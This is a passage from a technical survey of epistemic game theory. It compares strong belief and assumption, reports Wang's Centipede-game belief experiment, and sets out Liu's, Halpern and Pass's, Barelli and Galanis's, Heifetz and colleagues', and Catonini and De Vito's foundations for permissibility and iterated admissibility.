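Under both strong belief and assumption, a player holds on to a hypothesis for as long as possible. In *The relationship between strong belief and assumption*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2023) worked out exactly how the two are related by translating between conditional probability systems and lexicographic beliefs.

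A lexicographic belief yields a conditional system by the conditioning rule described earlier. With the belief "O, then IO, then II" in Game 4, Bob is initially certain of O and becomes certain of IO if Ann continues. To translate in the opposite direction, one starts with the initial belief, sets aside every observable event to which it gives positive probability, and takes the player's belief conditional on what remains as the second measure. One repeats this until nothing remains. Bob's conditional beliefs yield only "O, then IO", because Ann's continuing is a single observable event and he already has a belief about it. The resulting belief omits II, so it is no longer cautious.

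Assumption implies strong belief if every possible observation is an open set, as it is in a finite game. An assumed event has probability one at every level up to some point and zero at every later level. If an observation is consistent with the event, at least one of the levels that give the event probability one also gives the observation positive probability. The first level that gives the observation positive probability determines the new belief, so the new belief also gives the event probability one.

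Strong belief does not imply assumption. In the shortened belief "O, then IO", Bob strongly believes that Ann plays O, IO or II, which is trivially true, but he does not assume it because he gives II probability zero. The two concepts can differ even with full support. In an example from Brandenburger and colleagues, a player has three measures over the numbers between 0 and 2. The first is uniform between 0 and 1, the second gives probability one to the number 1, and the third is uniform between 1 and 2. She does not assume that the number differs from 1, because she considers 1 before the numbers above it. But she strongly believes it if she can observe only open sets. Any open set that contains 1 also contains numbers just below it, so after such an observation she still uses her first measure.

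They prove that a player with a full-support lexicographic belief assumes an event exactly when she strongly believes it under some corresponding conditional system with full support and enough observable events. These events, together with the empty set, must form a finite collection closed under complements and unions. Game trees do not usually provide such a collection. In Game 4, for example, Bob can observe that Ann has continued, but he never has to choose after observing that she has stopped. Assumption therefore requires more of Bob than strong belief does, since he must rank possibilities that no move in the game could distinguish.

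### Beliefs measured in the laboratory

Players in Centipede experiments seldom stop as early as backward induction predicts. Their moves alone do not show whether they are irrational or doubt the rationality of others, so Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked players directly about their beliefs. The experiment had 120 students from the University of Pittsburgh, in ten sessions of 12. Each student played 15 rounds in a fixed role and was randomly rematched after each round.

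Half of the students played a three-move Centipede in which the first player could stop for (20, 10), the second for (10, 40), and the first again for (40, 30) or continue for (25, 45). The other half played a version in which the payoffs always summed to 50. In both versions, continuing was worthwhile for the first player if the second would continue with a probability above 1/3, as in Game 4. It was worthwhile for the second player if the first would continue at the end with a probability above 2/3. Each version produced 450 games.

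All players stated their full plans in advance. The first players then predicted whether the second would continue. The second players assigned percentages to six combinations of the first player's plan and prediction, and gave new percentages if the first player had continued. The experiment rewarded accurate predictions. The two sets of percentages show how the second players revised their beliefs after a surprise.

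In both versions, players did not always choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs. First players chose it more often in the constant-sum game (p = 0.02), and there was weaker evidence that second players did too (p = 0.09). First players were also more likely in that game to be rational and believe that the second player was rational (p = 0.03). But once the first player had continued, few second players were certain that the first player was rational and believed the second player to be rational. Such certainty was, if anything, rarer in the constant-sum game (p = 0.09).

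These results count against common strong belief in rationality as a description of actual players, but the test was strict. A second player counted as believing in the first player's rationality only if the percentages for rational combinations added up to 100. A cautious player who reserved one percent for a mistake would have failed. Percentages also cannot distinguish possibilities a player rules out from those the player deems infinitely unlikely, so the experiment did not test lexicographic beliefs. The strictness of the test does not as easily explain the differences between the two versions, since it applied to both.

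Wang explains them by supposing that some players care about the total payoff as well as their own. In the first version, the total rises from 30 to 70 as the game continues, while in the second it stays the same. A first player who continues may be rational but want something other than the most money. A second player who allows for this need not conclude that the first has made a mistake.

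## Uncertain payoffs in place of irrational opponents, 2017 to 2021

Like the second players in Wang's experiment, a cautious player can allow for an opponent with unusual aims, even before the game starts. Ann has to consider choices that make no sense for Bob. If she knows his payoffs, she can only regard these choices as mistakes, but if she isn't completely sure what he wants, she can regard them as sensible for a Bob with different payoffs.

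Dekel and Fudenberg argued in 1990 that players who are unsure what others will do may well be unsure about their payoffs too. Perea and Roy (2017), in *A new epistemic characterization of ε-proper rationalizability*, turned this idea into conditions on beliefs, using ordinary probabilities. Liu extended their approach to lexicographic beliefs in two 2018 preprints. Liu's subsequent article appeared in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, online in October 2020 and in the March 2021 issue.

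### Types with their own payoffs

In the earlier models, a type represented a belief, and both players knew the payoffs. In Liu's lexicographic model with incomplete information, a type has both a payoff function and a lexicographic belief about the opponent's choice and type. Ann's belief about Bob's type is therefore a belief about both his payoffs and his beliefs. Two of his types can hold the same belief and differ only in their payoffs. A choice is rational for a type if it is optimal under that type's belief and payoffs. The payoffs in the game's table are called the original payoffs.

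Caution now requires Ann to deem each of Bob's choices possible together with each *belief* of his that she deems possible, rather than with each type she deems possible, and his payoffs may vary from one choice to another. Perea and Roy define caution in the same way for ordinary probabilities. Full belief in rationality is defined as before.

These definitions make caution and full belief in rationality consistent. When Ann knew Bob's payoffs, caution forced her to combine all his choices with the same type, and they could all be rational for that type only if it was indifferent among them. Now she can combine each choice with a different type. Such types always exist, because for any lexicographic belief and any set of choices, Liu constructs payoffs that make every choice in the set optimal. A choice in the set has a payoff of 1 if the opponent does something that has positive probability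 at the first level, and all other payoffs are 0. The expected payoff at the first level is therefore 1 for each choice in the set and 0 for every other choice.

Full belief in rationality requires little when payoffs can be anything, because a Bob who always gets the same payoff, like the "crazy" type in Dekel and Fudenberg's proof, is rational whatever he does. If Ann has her original payoffs and we require only common full belief in caution and in rationality, she can hold any belief about Bob's choices that excludes none of them, so she can make any admissible choice. In Game 2, for example, she could go to pub A because she thinks Bob probably likes E or F best. To make a sharper prediction, we need a condition that ties Bob's payoffs to the original ones.

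### A model for Game 1

In Game 1, Ann gets 1 from A if Bob chooses C and nothing otherwise, while Bob gets 1 from D and nothing from C. Liu's model has two types for each player:

| Type | Payoffs | Belief | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's a | original | D with b, then C with b′ | A |
| Ann's a′ | original, except that B pays 1 against D | same as a | B |
| Bob's b | original | A with a, then B with a′ | D |
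| Bob's b′ | original, except that C pays 2 against A | same as b | C |

Type a is cautious. Types b and b′ hold the same belief, so Ann deems only one belief of Bob's possible, and she deems both D and C possible together with that belief. She would not be cautious under the earlier definition, because she rules out type b choosing C.

Ann also fully believes that Bob is rational, because both pairs she deems possible consist of a type and a choice that is rational for it. D is rational for b because it is better than C whatever Ann does. C is rational for b′ because its expected payoff at the first level is 2, compared with 1 for D.

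Finally, Ann has primary belief in the original payoffs, which means her first measure gives positive probability only to types of Bob with those payoffs. Here it gives probability one to b, and the altered payoffs of b′ appear only at her second level.

Type a′ holds the same belief as a, so it has the same three properties. Bob's types have them too, because A is rational for a, B is rational for a′, and his first measure gives probability one to a. All four types consider only types in the model possible, so they express common full belief in caution, in rationality and in primary belief in the original payoffs.

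Ann's belief about Bob's choice is still "D first, C second", as in the model with known payoffs, but her explanation of C has changed. She now considers a Bob who would like to choose C, whereas in the earlier model she considered one who would act against his own interests.

### Permissible choices without irrational opponents

Liu proves that these three conditions yield exactly the permissible choices. A choice of Ann's is permissible if and only if some finite model contains a type of hers with these properties:

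- The type has her original payoffs, and the choice is rational for it.
- The type expresses common full belief in caution, in the opponent's rationality, and in primary belief in the original payoffs.

The choices that satisfy these conditions are therefore those that survive the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. In Game 2, Ann can go to B or C but no longer to A. At her first level, Bob has his original payoffs and is rational, so he goes to D.

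The proof translates models with known payoffs into models with uncertain payoffs and back. The first translation sorts the choices of each of Bob's types from best to worst under that type's belief, grouping those between which he is indifferent. It then replaces the type with one new type for each group, all with the same belief as the original. The new type for the best group has the original payoffs, and each of the others has payoffs that make its own group optimal. After doing the same for Ann's types, the translation replaces each pair of a choice and an old type in every belief with the same choice and the new type for which it is optimal.

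All types in the resulting model fully believe in the opponent's rationality, because each choice now comes with a type for which it is optimal. If a type was cautious before, its replacements are cautious too, since they consider the same choices with the same beliefs. If the old type also had primary belief in rationality, its first measure gave positive probability only to optimal choices. The new types for these choices have the original payoffs, so the replacements have primary belief in the original payoffs.

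The reverse translation merges all types that hold the same belief and gives them the original payoffs. Suppose Ann fully believes that Bob is rational, and she has primary belief in his original payoffs. Then every choice with positive probability under her first measure is optimal for Bob under those payoffs, and it remains optimal after the types are merged. Under her later measures, choices that were rational only because Bob had other payoffs become irrational, which primary belief in rationality allows.

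In both directions, each measure gives every choice the same probability as before, so the type with the original payoffs makes the same choice. In Game 1, the first translation turns the model with one type per player into the model in the table above, and the reverse translation undoes it.

One can object that the theorem only gives old beliefs a new description. At the first level, belief in rationality and the original payoffs amounts to primary belief in rationality as defined before. At later levels, full belief in rationality excludes no choice, because every choice is optimal under some payoffs. The theorem still shows that a cautious player need not expect mistakes. Liu wanted to keep rationality as a criterion for every level of a player's belief, since game theory takes it as a basic assumption. This requires Ann to give up full belief in the payoffs.

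Lexicographic beliefs also remove the need for the shrinking probabilities in Dekel and Fudenberg's theory, because other payoffs in Liu's model are infinitely less likely than the original ones from the start. Dekel and Fudenberg suggested using lexicographic beliefs to describe small doubts about payoffs within a single game. They also thought that players who revise their beliefs about payoffs only when surprised should start by believing in exactly the original payoffs, as they do under primary belief in the original payoffs.

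The theorem also holds with a weaker form of caution. Ann is weakly cautious if each of Bob's choices appears somewhere in her belief, whatever belief or payoffs of his she combines it with. Liu notes that other authors call this full support over the opponent's strategies. The proof again uses models with known payoffs. Suppose Ann considers Bob's types β and β′ possible but deems his choice E possible only with β′. Right after a level that gives the pair (E, β′) positive probability, we can insert a copy of that level in which β replaces β′ alongside E. The copy gives each of Bob's choices the same probability as the original level, so it cannot break a tie that the original left, and Ann's preferences don't change. Repeating this for every missing combination makes her cautious without changing the first level of her belief.

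The added levels can repeat earlier combinations, so this proof needs measures that may overlap. Liu allows overlap, unlike Brandenburger and colleagues in 2008.

### Payoffs ordered by distance

Under the three conditions above, B remains possible in Game 2 because Ann may consider a Bob who likes F best before one who likes E best. Perea and Roy restrict this order to characterize Schuhmacher's version of proper rationalizability, in which a worse choice has at most ε times the probability of a better one. Their theorem matches each belief that meets Schuhmacher's conditions with an equivalent belief in a model with uncertain payoffs. In that model, there is common belief that players are cautious, that their beliefs about the opponent's payoffs center on the original ones to a degree that depends on ε, and that they explain each choice by payoffs as close as possible to the original.

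Liu measures how close payoffs are by the Euclidean distance,

d(v, u) = √Σ(v(s) − u(s))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs s of choices by the two players. For proper rationalizability, Liu requires common full belief in caution and in two further conditions. Both compare types of Bob's that hold the same belief:

- *Centered belief.* Ann deems types with payoffs nearer to the original infinitely more likely than types with payoffs farther away.
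- *Better choices have nearer payoffs.* If Bob would prefer one choice to another under the original payoffs, Ann combines the better choice with nearer payoffs than the worse one.

Together, these conditions imply respect of preferences, because a better choice comes with nearer payoffs and nearer payoffs come earlier in Ann's belief. Liu proves that a choice is properly rationalizable if and only if it is rational for such a type with Ann's original payoffs.

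In Liu's model of Game 2, Bob thinks Ann is most likely to go to C, then B, then A. Ann's first measure gives probability one to a Bob with the original payoffs, who goes to D. Her second gives probability one to a Bob who gets 4 instead of 2 from going to E when she is at C, so he goes to E. Her third gives probability one to a Bob who also gets 5 instead of 1 from going to F when she is at C, so he goes to F. The distances of these payoffs from the original are 0, 2 and about 4.5. Ann therefore thinks Bob is most likely to go to D, then E, then F, and she chooses C.

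Liu could not simply adopt Perea and Roy's third condition, because the closest payoffs that explain a choice may not exist under a lexicographic belief. In Liu's example, Ann's original payoffs are:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ann considers D first, E second and F third, so she prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose Bob wants to explain why she might choose B. If B paid slightly more than 1 against D, it would be her best choice, because she considers D first. Any increase is enough, so a smaller one would always work too, but with no increase A is better again. Therefore, among the payoffs that explain B, none are closest to the original ones.

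Bob can explain C in the same way, by raising its payoff against D. Whatever payoffs he uses to explain B, he can find payoffs closer to the original ones that explain C, although Ann likes C less than B. The size of the change needed to explain a choice therefore doesn't show which choice is better.

This problem does not arise with ordinary probabilities. Suppose Ann gives D, E and F probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The expected payoffs of A, B and C are then 1, 0.99 and 0.91. Bob has to close a gap of 0.01 to make B optimal and a gap of 0.09 to make C optimal. Closing a gap exactly produces a tie, which is enough to make a choice optimal, so closest payoffs exist, and they are closer for B than for C. As the probabilities of E and F approach zero, both gaps shrink to zero, and under the lexicographic belief both are zero at the first level.

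Liu's condition avoids the problem by comparing only the payoffs that a player deems possible. Bob could explain B by supposing that B gives Ann 2 against D, and explain C by supposing that, in addition, C gives her 3 against D. Liu proves that a suitable sequence of payoffs always exists by going through the choices from best to worst and raising the payoffs of each until it becomes optimal. But there are many such sequences. Perea and Roy's condition derives the order of the explanations from how much the payoffs must change, whereas Liu's requires the players to choose payoffs that give the right order.

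Weaker versions of the two conditions again yield the permissible choices. Ann's first measure can give positive probability to one of Bob's types only if its payoffs are the nearest to the original among the types she deems possible with the same belief. She also has to pair his best choices with payoffs nearer to the original than those she pairs with any of his other choices. Weak caution is not enough for this theorem or the one for proper rationalizability. If Ann deemed only one choice possible with a certain belief of Bob's, its payoffs would be the nearest because she considered no others, even if the choice was bad.

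Neither theorem that uses distance requires Ann to believe that Bob is rational. In Game 1, she could pair D with the Bob who gets 2 from C against A and so prefers C. She could then pair C with a Bob whose payoffs are even farther from the original because he also gets 5 from D against A, which makes him prefer D. Both pairs are irrational, but D is the better choice under the original payoffs, and it comes first with nearer payoffs. All the conditions hold, and Ann still chooses A. Adding full belief in rationality would not change either theorem, because the types that Liu constructs already have it.

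### Iterated admissibility

To characterize iterated admissibility, Liu returns to the distinction between the original payoffs and all others, without measuring distance. At the first order, Ann has to meet two conditions in addition to caution:

- She deems every choice-type pair in which Bob's type is cautious and has the original payoffs infinitely more likely than every other pair.
- For each choice that is rational for some cautious Bob with the original payoffs, in this model or any other, she deems such a Bob possible.

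Liu calls the second condition the assumption that every good choice is supported. It corresponds to the richness condition in Perea's finite version of assumption. At each higher order, the same conditions apply to Bob's types that also meet the conditions at all lower orders. A choice is iteratively admissible if and only if it is rational for a type that has the original payoffs, meets these conditions at every order, and expresses common full belief in caution and rationality.

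In the spy game, Bob wants to watch Ann. D is a good choice for him, and so is F if he expects her at A. Ann must therefore consider both choices possible for a Bob with the original payoffs. E is always worse for him than D, so she can explain E only by supposing that he has other payoffs, which come later in her belief. She goes to B, as she does under assumption of rationality with known payoffs.

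In Dekel and Fudenberg's model, a player can respond to any surprise by revising beliefs about the opponent's payoffs, even if there is a simpler explanation. They suggested refining the theory by requiring players to look first for an explanation that preserves common knowledge of rationality and payoffs. Liu's conditions for iterated admissibility impose a comparable order on Ann's beliefs before play begins. Where she can, she explains Bob's choices by beliefs he might hold if he had the original payoffs, and she uses other payoffs only for the remaining choices. Under the conditions for permissibility, she may use other payoffs sooner.

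In a single step of reasoning, a belief can always both assume the opponent's rationality and respect the opponent's preferences. Ann can put all the rational choices of the types she considers at her first level, their second-best choices at the next, and so on. Liu therefore describes iterated admissibility and proper rationalizability as incomparable but compatible, but the full conditions aren't always compatible, since they lead Ann to different pubs in the spy game. Asheim and Perea (2017), in *Algorithms for cautious reasoning in games*, give a sufficient condition under which iterated admissibility does not exclude any properly rationalizable strategy.

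### Limits of the distance conditions

Euclidean distance can be large between payoff functions that represent the same preferences. Multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by ten, for example, moves them far from the original without changing his choices. Liu therefore also considers an ordinal distance, which counts the pairs of choices that a player with a given belief would rank differently under the two payoff functions. In the model of Game 2, the payoffs that make E optimal reverse Bob's ranking of D and E, so their distance from the original payoffs is 1. The payoffs that make F optimal reverse all three comparisons, so their distance is 3. Multiplying payoffs by ten reverses no comparisons, so the distance is 0. Liu's theorems hold with either measure.

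The assumption that nearer payoffs are infinitely more likely is harder to justify. Ann may have reason to think that if Bob does not like D best, he likes F best, perhaps because a friend of his works there. Under the conditions for proper rationalizability, she can't use this information if she deems E and F possible with the same belief of Bob's. With known payoffs, she had to believe that worse mistakes are less likely. Uncertain payoffs replace this with an assumption about tastes, which seems no easier to defend in general. The theorem that combines rationality with primary belief in the original payoffs needs no such assumption.

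Liu also considers only two players, as do Perea and Roy. If Ann faces several opponents, each possibility in her belief specifies a choice and a type for each of them, so it involves several distances. It is not obvious whether she should consider a possibility in which one opponent has very different payoffs before or after one in which two opponents have slightly different payoffs. Liu expects the results to extend to more players once someone finds a suitable way to combine the distances.

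### What choices can reveal

Since the same choices are possible under both accounts, an observer cannot tell from Ann's choice whether she doubts Bob's rationality or his payoffs. Liu draws this conclusion for permissibility, proper rationalizability and iterated admissibility. Offering Ann bets on Bob's choice would not help either, because she considers D first and C second in both models of Game 1, so her ranking of the bets is the same in both. A bet on Bob's payoffs could distinguish the two accounts, but only if someone could find out his payoffs.

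The difference can matter if the players move again after a surprise. Bob may expect Ann to return to her usual behavior if he thinks she made a mistake, but he has reason to expect similar behavior again if he thinks she has other payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma played three times. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Weak dominance excludes cooperation in the last round, but their procedure does not exclude it in earlier rounds.

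Suppose Bob is almost sure that Ann has the usual payoffs and will always defect, but thinks she might have unusual payoffs that lead her to cooperate in the first two rounds, and in the third if he cooperated in the second. If she cooperates in the first round, he may conclude that she has the unusual payoffs and cooperate in the second round so that she will cooperate in the third. An Ann with the usual payoffs may then cooperate once to exploit him. This requires the players' expectations to be inconsistent, because Bob must think such a trick unlikely. In a Nash equilibrium, where expectations are correct, an Ann with the usual payoffs may still try the trick occasionally, but the probability that she does goes to zero as the doubts about payoffs vanish.

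*Proper Belief Revision and Rationalizability in Dynamic Games*, by Andrés Perea (publishing as Perea ý Monsuwé), restricts what players may infer about payoffs after an unexpected move. At every point in the game, players must believe that their opponents are carrying out optimal strategies. They may revise their beliefs about an opponent's payoffs, but not about how the opponent ranks two strategies that could both have led to the current point.

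In Game 4, Bob might explain Ann's decision to continue by supposing that she cares about the total payoff. The total is highest if she continues again at the third node, so he would continue and expect to get 4. Perea's restriction rules out this explanation if Bob initially believed that Ann preferred IO (continue, then stop) to II (continue twice). Both plans lead to his node, so he must still hold that belief there. He can revise his view of why she did not stop at once, but he expects her to stop at the third node, so he stops at the second.

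## Cautious belief and other foundations, 2009 to 2025

Liu let Ann be uncertain about Bob's payoffs. Other theorists kept the payoffs known and tried to replace "assumption", the notion of belief used in the impossibility theorem. Most of their accounts again yield iterated admissibility, but one yields permissibility and another yields a new solution concept.

### "All I know"

Halpern and Pass (2018) use ordinary probabilities in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, first presented in 2009. Ann satisfies level 1 if she plays a best reply to a measure that gives each of Bob's strategies positive probability. She satisfies level k + 1 if she plays a best reply, is certain that Bob satisfies level k, and gives positive probability to every strategy he could play while satisfying it. All she knows about his choice, then, is that he satisfies level k.

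In Game 3, Ann's best reply to L is U, her best reply to R is D, and U weakly dominates M. Bob prefers L if she plays M, prefers R if she plays D, and is indifferent if she plays U. At level 1, Ann can therefore play U or D, and Bob can play either strategy. At level 2, Bob gives positive probability to U and D but none to M, so he plays R. At level 3, Ann is certain of R and plays D. Halpern and Pass prove that a strategy survives k rounds of iterated admissibility exactly when a player could choose it at every level up to k. Finite models are enough for this result.

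The theorem has to cover every level because a later level can allow a strategy that an earlier one excluded. In Game 1, Ann is certain at level 2 that Bob plays D, so B is as good for her as A, and only level 1 excludes B. No state satisfies all levels at once, because level 1 requires Ann to give C positive probability and level 2 requires her to give it zero probability. A state also cannot satisfy all levels from some point on. Ann would have to be certain that Bob satisfies all levels from one step lower, he would have to be certain that she satisfies all levels from a step lower still, and so on down to level 1, where one of them would have to satisfy all levels at once. The theory therefore has no counterpart to common assumption of rationality.

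The language used to describe Bob determines what Ann must consider. In the version above, it describes only his strategies. Halpern and Pass also consider a language that describes his beliefs. Ann then gives positive probability to every statement about Bob in that language that is consistent with his level. The theorem still holds, but the language must be countable, because no measure can give positive probability to each of uncountably many mutually exclusive statements. They therefore allow probabilities to be compared only with rational numbers.

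This account does not solve Samuelson's puzzle, since Ann uses C to justify A at one level and rules C out at the next. Halpern and Pass's *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) addresses the puzzle by returning to lexicographic beliefs. All Ann knows at level k + 1 is that Bob satisfies level k. If he doesn't, all she knows is that he satisfies level k − 1, and so on down. Halpern and Pass call this a "plan of retreat." At level 3 in Game 3, Ann first expects R, but if Bob turns out not to satisfy level 2, she considers both L and R possible. Her belief therefore covers all of Bob's strategies without a separate requirement of caution. As before, finite models are enough, and no state satisfies every level if both players have weakly dominated strategies.

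An approximate version of the 2019 theorem returns to ordinary probabilities. Ann assigns probability at least 1 − δ to Bob satisfying level k, and more than a small ε to each strategy consistent with that level. Similar conditions apply to what she would believe if she learned that he did not satisfy it. For every finite game and every small enough ε, there is a δ for which these conditions yield k rounds of iterated admissibility. The required values depend on the game, as they do in Borgers's theorem about approximate common knowledge.

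### Breaking ties with impossible events

Barelli and Galanis also give Ann a single probability measure, but they change the definition of rationality. Ann also has a list of sets of Bob's strategies. Each set contains the one before it, and the last contains all his strategies. She uses the list only when two options give her the same payoff against every strategy to which she gives positive probability.

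Suppose a strategy and some mixture are both best replies to Ann's measure. From each set on her list, Ann removes the other player's strategies that have positive probability under her measure. The strategy passes if it does at least as well as the mixture under some measure that gives positive probability to exactly the remaining strategies. The strategy is event-rational if it passes against every such mixture and for every set on the list.

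In Game 1, Ann can be certain that Bob plays D. A and B give her the same payoff against D, Bob's only other strategy is C, and only A passes the test. She chooses A without giving C even an infinitesimal probability. Barelli and Galanis compare her to a football coach choosing between two strikers. The other team's best defender is suspended, and the strikers are equally good against every line-up that team could field. The coach picks the one who would do better if the suspended defender played.

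Ann does not use the list just because strategies tie in expected utility. In Battigalli's game, U gives her payoffs of 4, 4 and 0 against L, C and R, M gives 0, 0 and 4, and D gives 3, 2 and 2. If she assigns probability 1/2 each to C and R, all three strategies have an expected payoff of 2. She does not use L to compare D with U, because their payoffs against C differ. She does use L to compare D with a coin toss between U and M, because D and the coin toss both give 2 against C and against R. Against L, D gives 3 and the coin toss gives 2, so D is event-rational.

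In a complete structure, common belief in event-rationality gives the permissible choices if belief means ordinary probability one at every order. Barelli and Galanis strengthen belief to validated belief to obtain iterated admissibility. Ann has a validated belief in an event if she gives it probability one and her list contains the set of all Bob's strategies that occur in the event.

Game 3 shows the difference. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann plays U, which leaves him indifferent between L and R. If his list contains only the set of all her strategies, he removes U and tests L against M and D. L passes because M might be much more likely than D. But only U and D are event-rational for Ann, so if Bob has a validated belief in her event-rationality, his list must also contain {U, D}. Removing U from that set leaves only D, and L fails against D. Bob therefore plays R, and if Ann expects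 this, she plays D.

Both common belief and common validated belief are possible in structures that are complete, continuous and compact. Compactness lets the players' reasoning reach its limit. No complete and continuous structure for lexicographic beliefs can be compact, because such beliefs can be arbitrarily long. This problem does not arise in Barelli and Galanis's framework, because Ann has only one measure and a finite game allows only finitely many lists.

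The drawback is that certainty no longer has its usual meaning. In Game 1, A and B differ only if Bob plays C, and Ann prefers A. By Savage's test, she therefore does not fully believe that Bob plays D, although she gives it probability one. Barelli and Galanis acknowledge that an event of probability zero can affect choices in their theory. One can reasonably ask whether Ann considers such an event impossible or whether the list is a second, unranked set of doubts.

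### Demoting strategies instead of deleting them

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019), in *Comprehensive Rationalizability*, kept a form of assumption and accepted a different set of choices. They observed that iterated admissibility forgets the strategies it deletes, although those strategies could still break ties. Their main example keeps Ann's payoffs from Battigalli's game and changes Bob's:

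| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 |
| D | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

Iterated admissibility deletes L and then stops. D survives because it is a best reply if C and R are equally likely. But U and M are then as good as D, and a cautious Ann could use L to break the tie. Against L, U gives her 4 and D gives her 3, so she no longer has a reason to play D. C is better than R for Bob only if Ann plays D, so he plays R, and she replies with M.

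Comprehensive rationalizability makes this reasoning precise. At each step, Ann has a lexicographic belief that covers all of Bob's strategies, with no strategy at more than one level. She must assume each set of Bob's strategies that survived an earlier step. Her own strategies survive the current step if they are optimal under some such belief. Bob's eliminated strategies stay in her belief but move to later levels, which is why Heifetz and colleagues speak of demotion. They prove that in every finite game, some strategies survive.

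One might expect this concept to refine iterated admissibility, since it makes more use of ties. Another of their examples shows that it does not:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 1 |
| D | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 |
| W | 5, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

C and R give Bob the same payoff against U and M, but C is better against D and R is better against W. Iterated admissibility deletes L, then W. C now weakly dominates R, so it deletes R too, and Ann's best reply to C is U. Under comprehensive rationalizability, Ann demotes L, after which Bob demotes D and W together. He may consider either D or W first, so both C and R survive, as do U and M. Iterated admissibility therefore gives the sharper prediction here, unlike in the earlier example, where comprehensive rationalizability does.

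The two concepts differ in whether Ann can consider it possible that an irrational Bob plays a strategy that a rational Bob might also play. Under iterated admissibility, D can be rational for Ann in the first of these examples if her second hypothesis includes both L and an irrational Bob who plays R. Heifetz and colleagues exclude this with a condition they call *strategic assumption*. If a strategy is rational for some type of Bob, Ann must attribute it only to types for which it is rational. In their analogy, someone who finds an unknown Dostoyevsky novel does not give even an infinitesimal probability to the possibility that a monkey typed it.

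They prove that rationality and common strategic assumption of rationality yield exactly the comprehensively rationalizable strategies in a universal type space, which contains a unique copy of every other type space's beliefs. Ann's belief must cover all of Bob's strategies but need not cover all his types, so the impossibility does not arise. She never needs more levels than Bob has strategies. The result relies on the ban on overlap that Dekel and colleagues criticized. Here the ban excludes repeated strategies as well as repeated strategy-type pairs.

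All comprehensively rationalizable strategies are permissible. They coincide with the iteratively admissible ones whenever one of the two players has only two strategies. They also coincide if, in every round of iterated admissibility, each surviving strategy is the only best reply among the survivors to some belief that includes all the opponent's strategies from the round before. The two concepts agree, for example, in a vote among three alternatives where the president's choice wins if all three voters disagree. Both predict that the other two voters will vote for the president's least preferred alternative.

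### Weak belief and permissibility

Catonini and De Vito returned to the original aim of justifying known solution concepts. They began with permissibility, whose foundation Brandenburger and colleagues had left as an open question in 2008. In a 2016 draft, published in 2020, Catonini and De Vito pointed to Blume and colleagues' notion of "infinitely more likely" as the obstacle. Under that notion, one event can be infinitely more likely than another even when a larger event that contains the first is not.

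In the coin example, heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but "heads or tails" is not. Catonini and De Vito instead use K. C. Lo's 1999 definition, which compares simpler bets. Ann deems E infinitely more likely than F if she prefers a bet on E to a bet on F whatever the winning prizes, provided both bets pay the same when she loses. This means that E has positive probability at an earlier level than F. Under this definition, "heads or tails" is infinitely more likely than the edge.

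Ann *weakly believes* an event if she deems it infinitely more likely than its complement in Lo's sense. This holds exactly when her first measure gives the event probability one, so weak belief is the same as primary belief. If Ann weakly believes an event, she also weakly believes every event that contains it, so the hierarchy of beliefs doesn't need to repeat its earlier conditions.

Catonini and De Vito use Liu's weak caution, under which a type of Ann's is cautious if each of Bob's strategies appears somewhere in its belief. A strategy-type pair is cautiously rational if the type is cautious and the strategy is optimal for it. They prove that cautious rationality and common weak belief in cautious rationality yield the permissible choices in the universal type structure, which represents every hierarchy of lexicographic beliefs that some type can have. Finite models had already linked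 permissible choices to common full belief in caution and primary belief in rationality. The new result does not depend on a specially chosen model and requires only weak belief in the opponent's caution.

### Cautious belief

To reach iterated admissibility, Ann must also take account of everything a rational Bob might do before she considers an irrational one. Catonini and De Vito express this with *cautious belief*, in a paper they circulated in 2023 and published in 2024. Ann cautiously believes an event E if there is a level m such that

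- every measure up to level m gives E probability one, and
- for every strategy of Bob's that occurs in E, one of these measures gives positive probability to the part of E in which he plays it.

Each of these parts is then infinitely more likely, in Lo's sense, than the complement of E. Ann is cautious exactly when she cautiously believes the set of all strategy-type pairs.

Cautious belief differs from assumption in two ways. It requires Ann to consider every strategy in E, but not every open region of types. It also places no restriction on the measures after level m, which may again assign probability to parts of E in any proportions. Weak assumption differs from assumption only in the first way.

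Like assumption, cautious belief in an event does not always imply cautious belief in a larger one. If Ann in Game 2 considers D first and then gives E and F probability 1/2 each, she cautiously believes that Bob plays D. She does not cautiously believe that he plays D or E, since E appears no earlier than F. But the implication does hold when the larger event involves no additional strategies of Bob's, because adding types alone gives her nothing new to take into account. What follows depends on this limited form of monotonicity.

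The hierarchy is cumulative. Order 1 is cautious rationality, and each further order adds cautious belief that the opponent meets the previous one. The following model of Game 3 has two types for each player:

| Type | Belief | Optimal choice | Orders met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's a₁ | L with b₁, then R with b₂ | U | 1 and 2 |
| Ann's a₂ | R with b₂, then L with b₁ | D | all |
| Bob's b₁ | U with a₁, then M with a₁, then D with a₂ | L | 1 |
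| Bob's b₂ | D with a₂, then U with a₁, then M with a₁ | R | all |

U and D are each rational for one of Ann's types. Type b₁ fails order 2 because it considers the irrational M before D. This excludes b₁, so a₁, which first expects b₁ to play L, fails order 3. Types a₂ and b₂ satisfy every order and play D and R respectively, the iteratively admissible strategies.

A type structure is terminal for finite structures if one can map every finite structure into it without changing any type's hierarchy of beliefs. Catonini and De Vito prove that, in such a structure, the strategies consistent with the first m orders are those that survive m rounds of iterated admissibility. The strategies consistent with all orders are exactly the iteratively admissible ones.

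The proof starts with a finite model like the one above and maps it into the larger structure, preserving caution and optimality. The larger structure may contain many other types of Bob's for which L or R is rational. Type a₂ ignores them but still cautiously believes that Bob is rational, because they add no strategies. The other half of the proof combines the relevant measures into one, as in the theorem of Brandenburger and colleagues.

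### Why the levels do not run out

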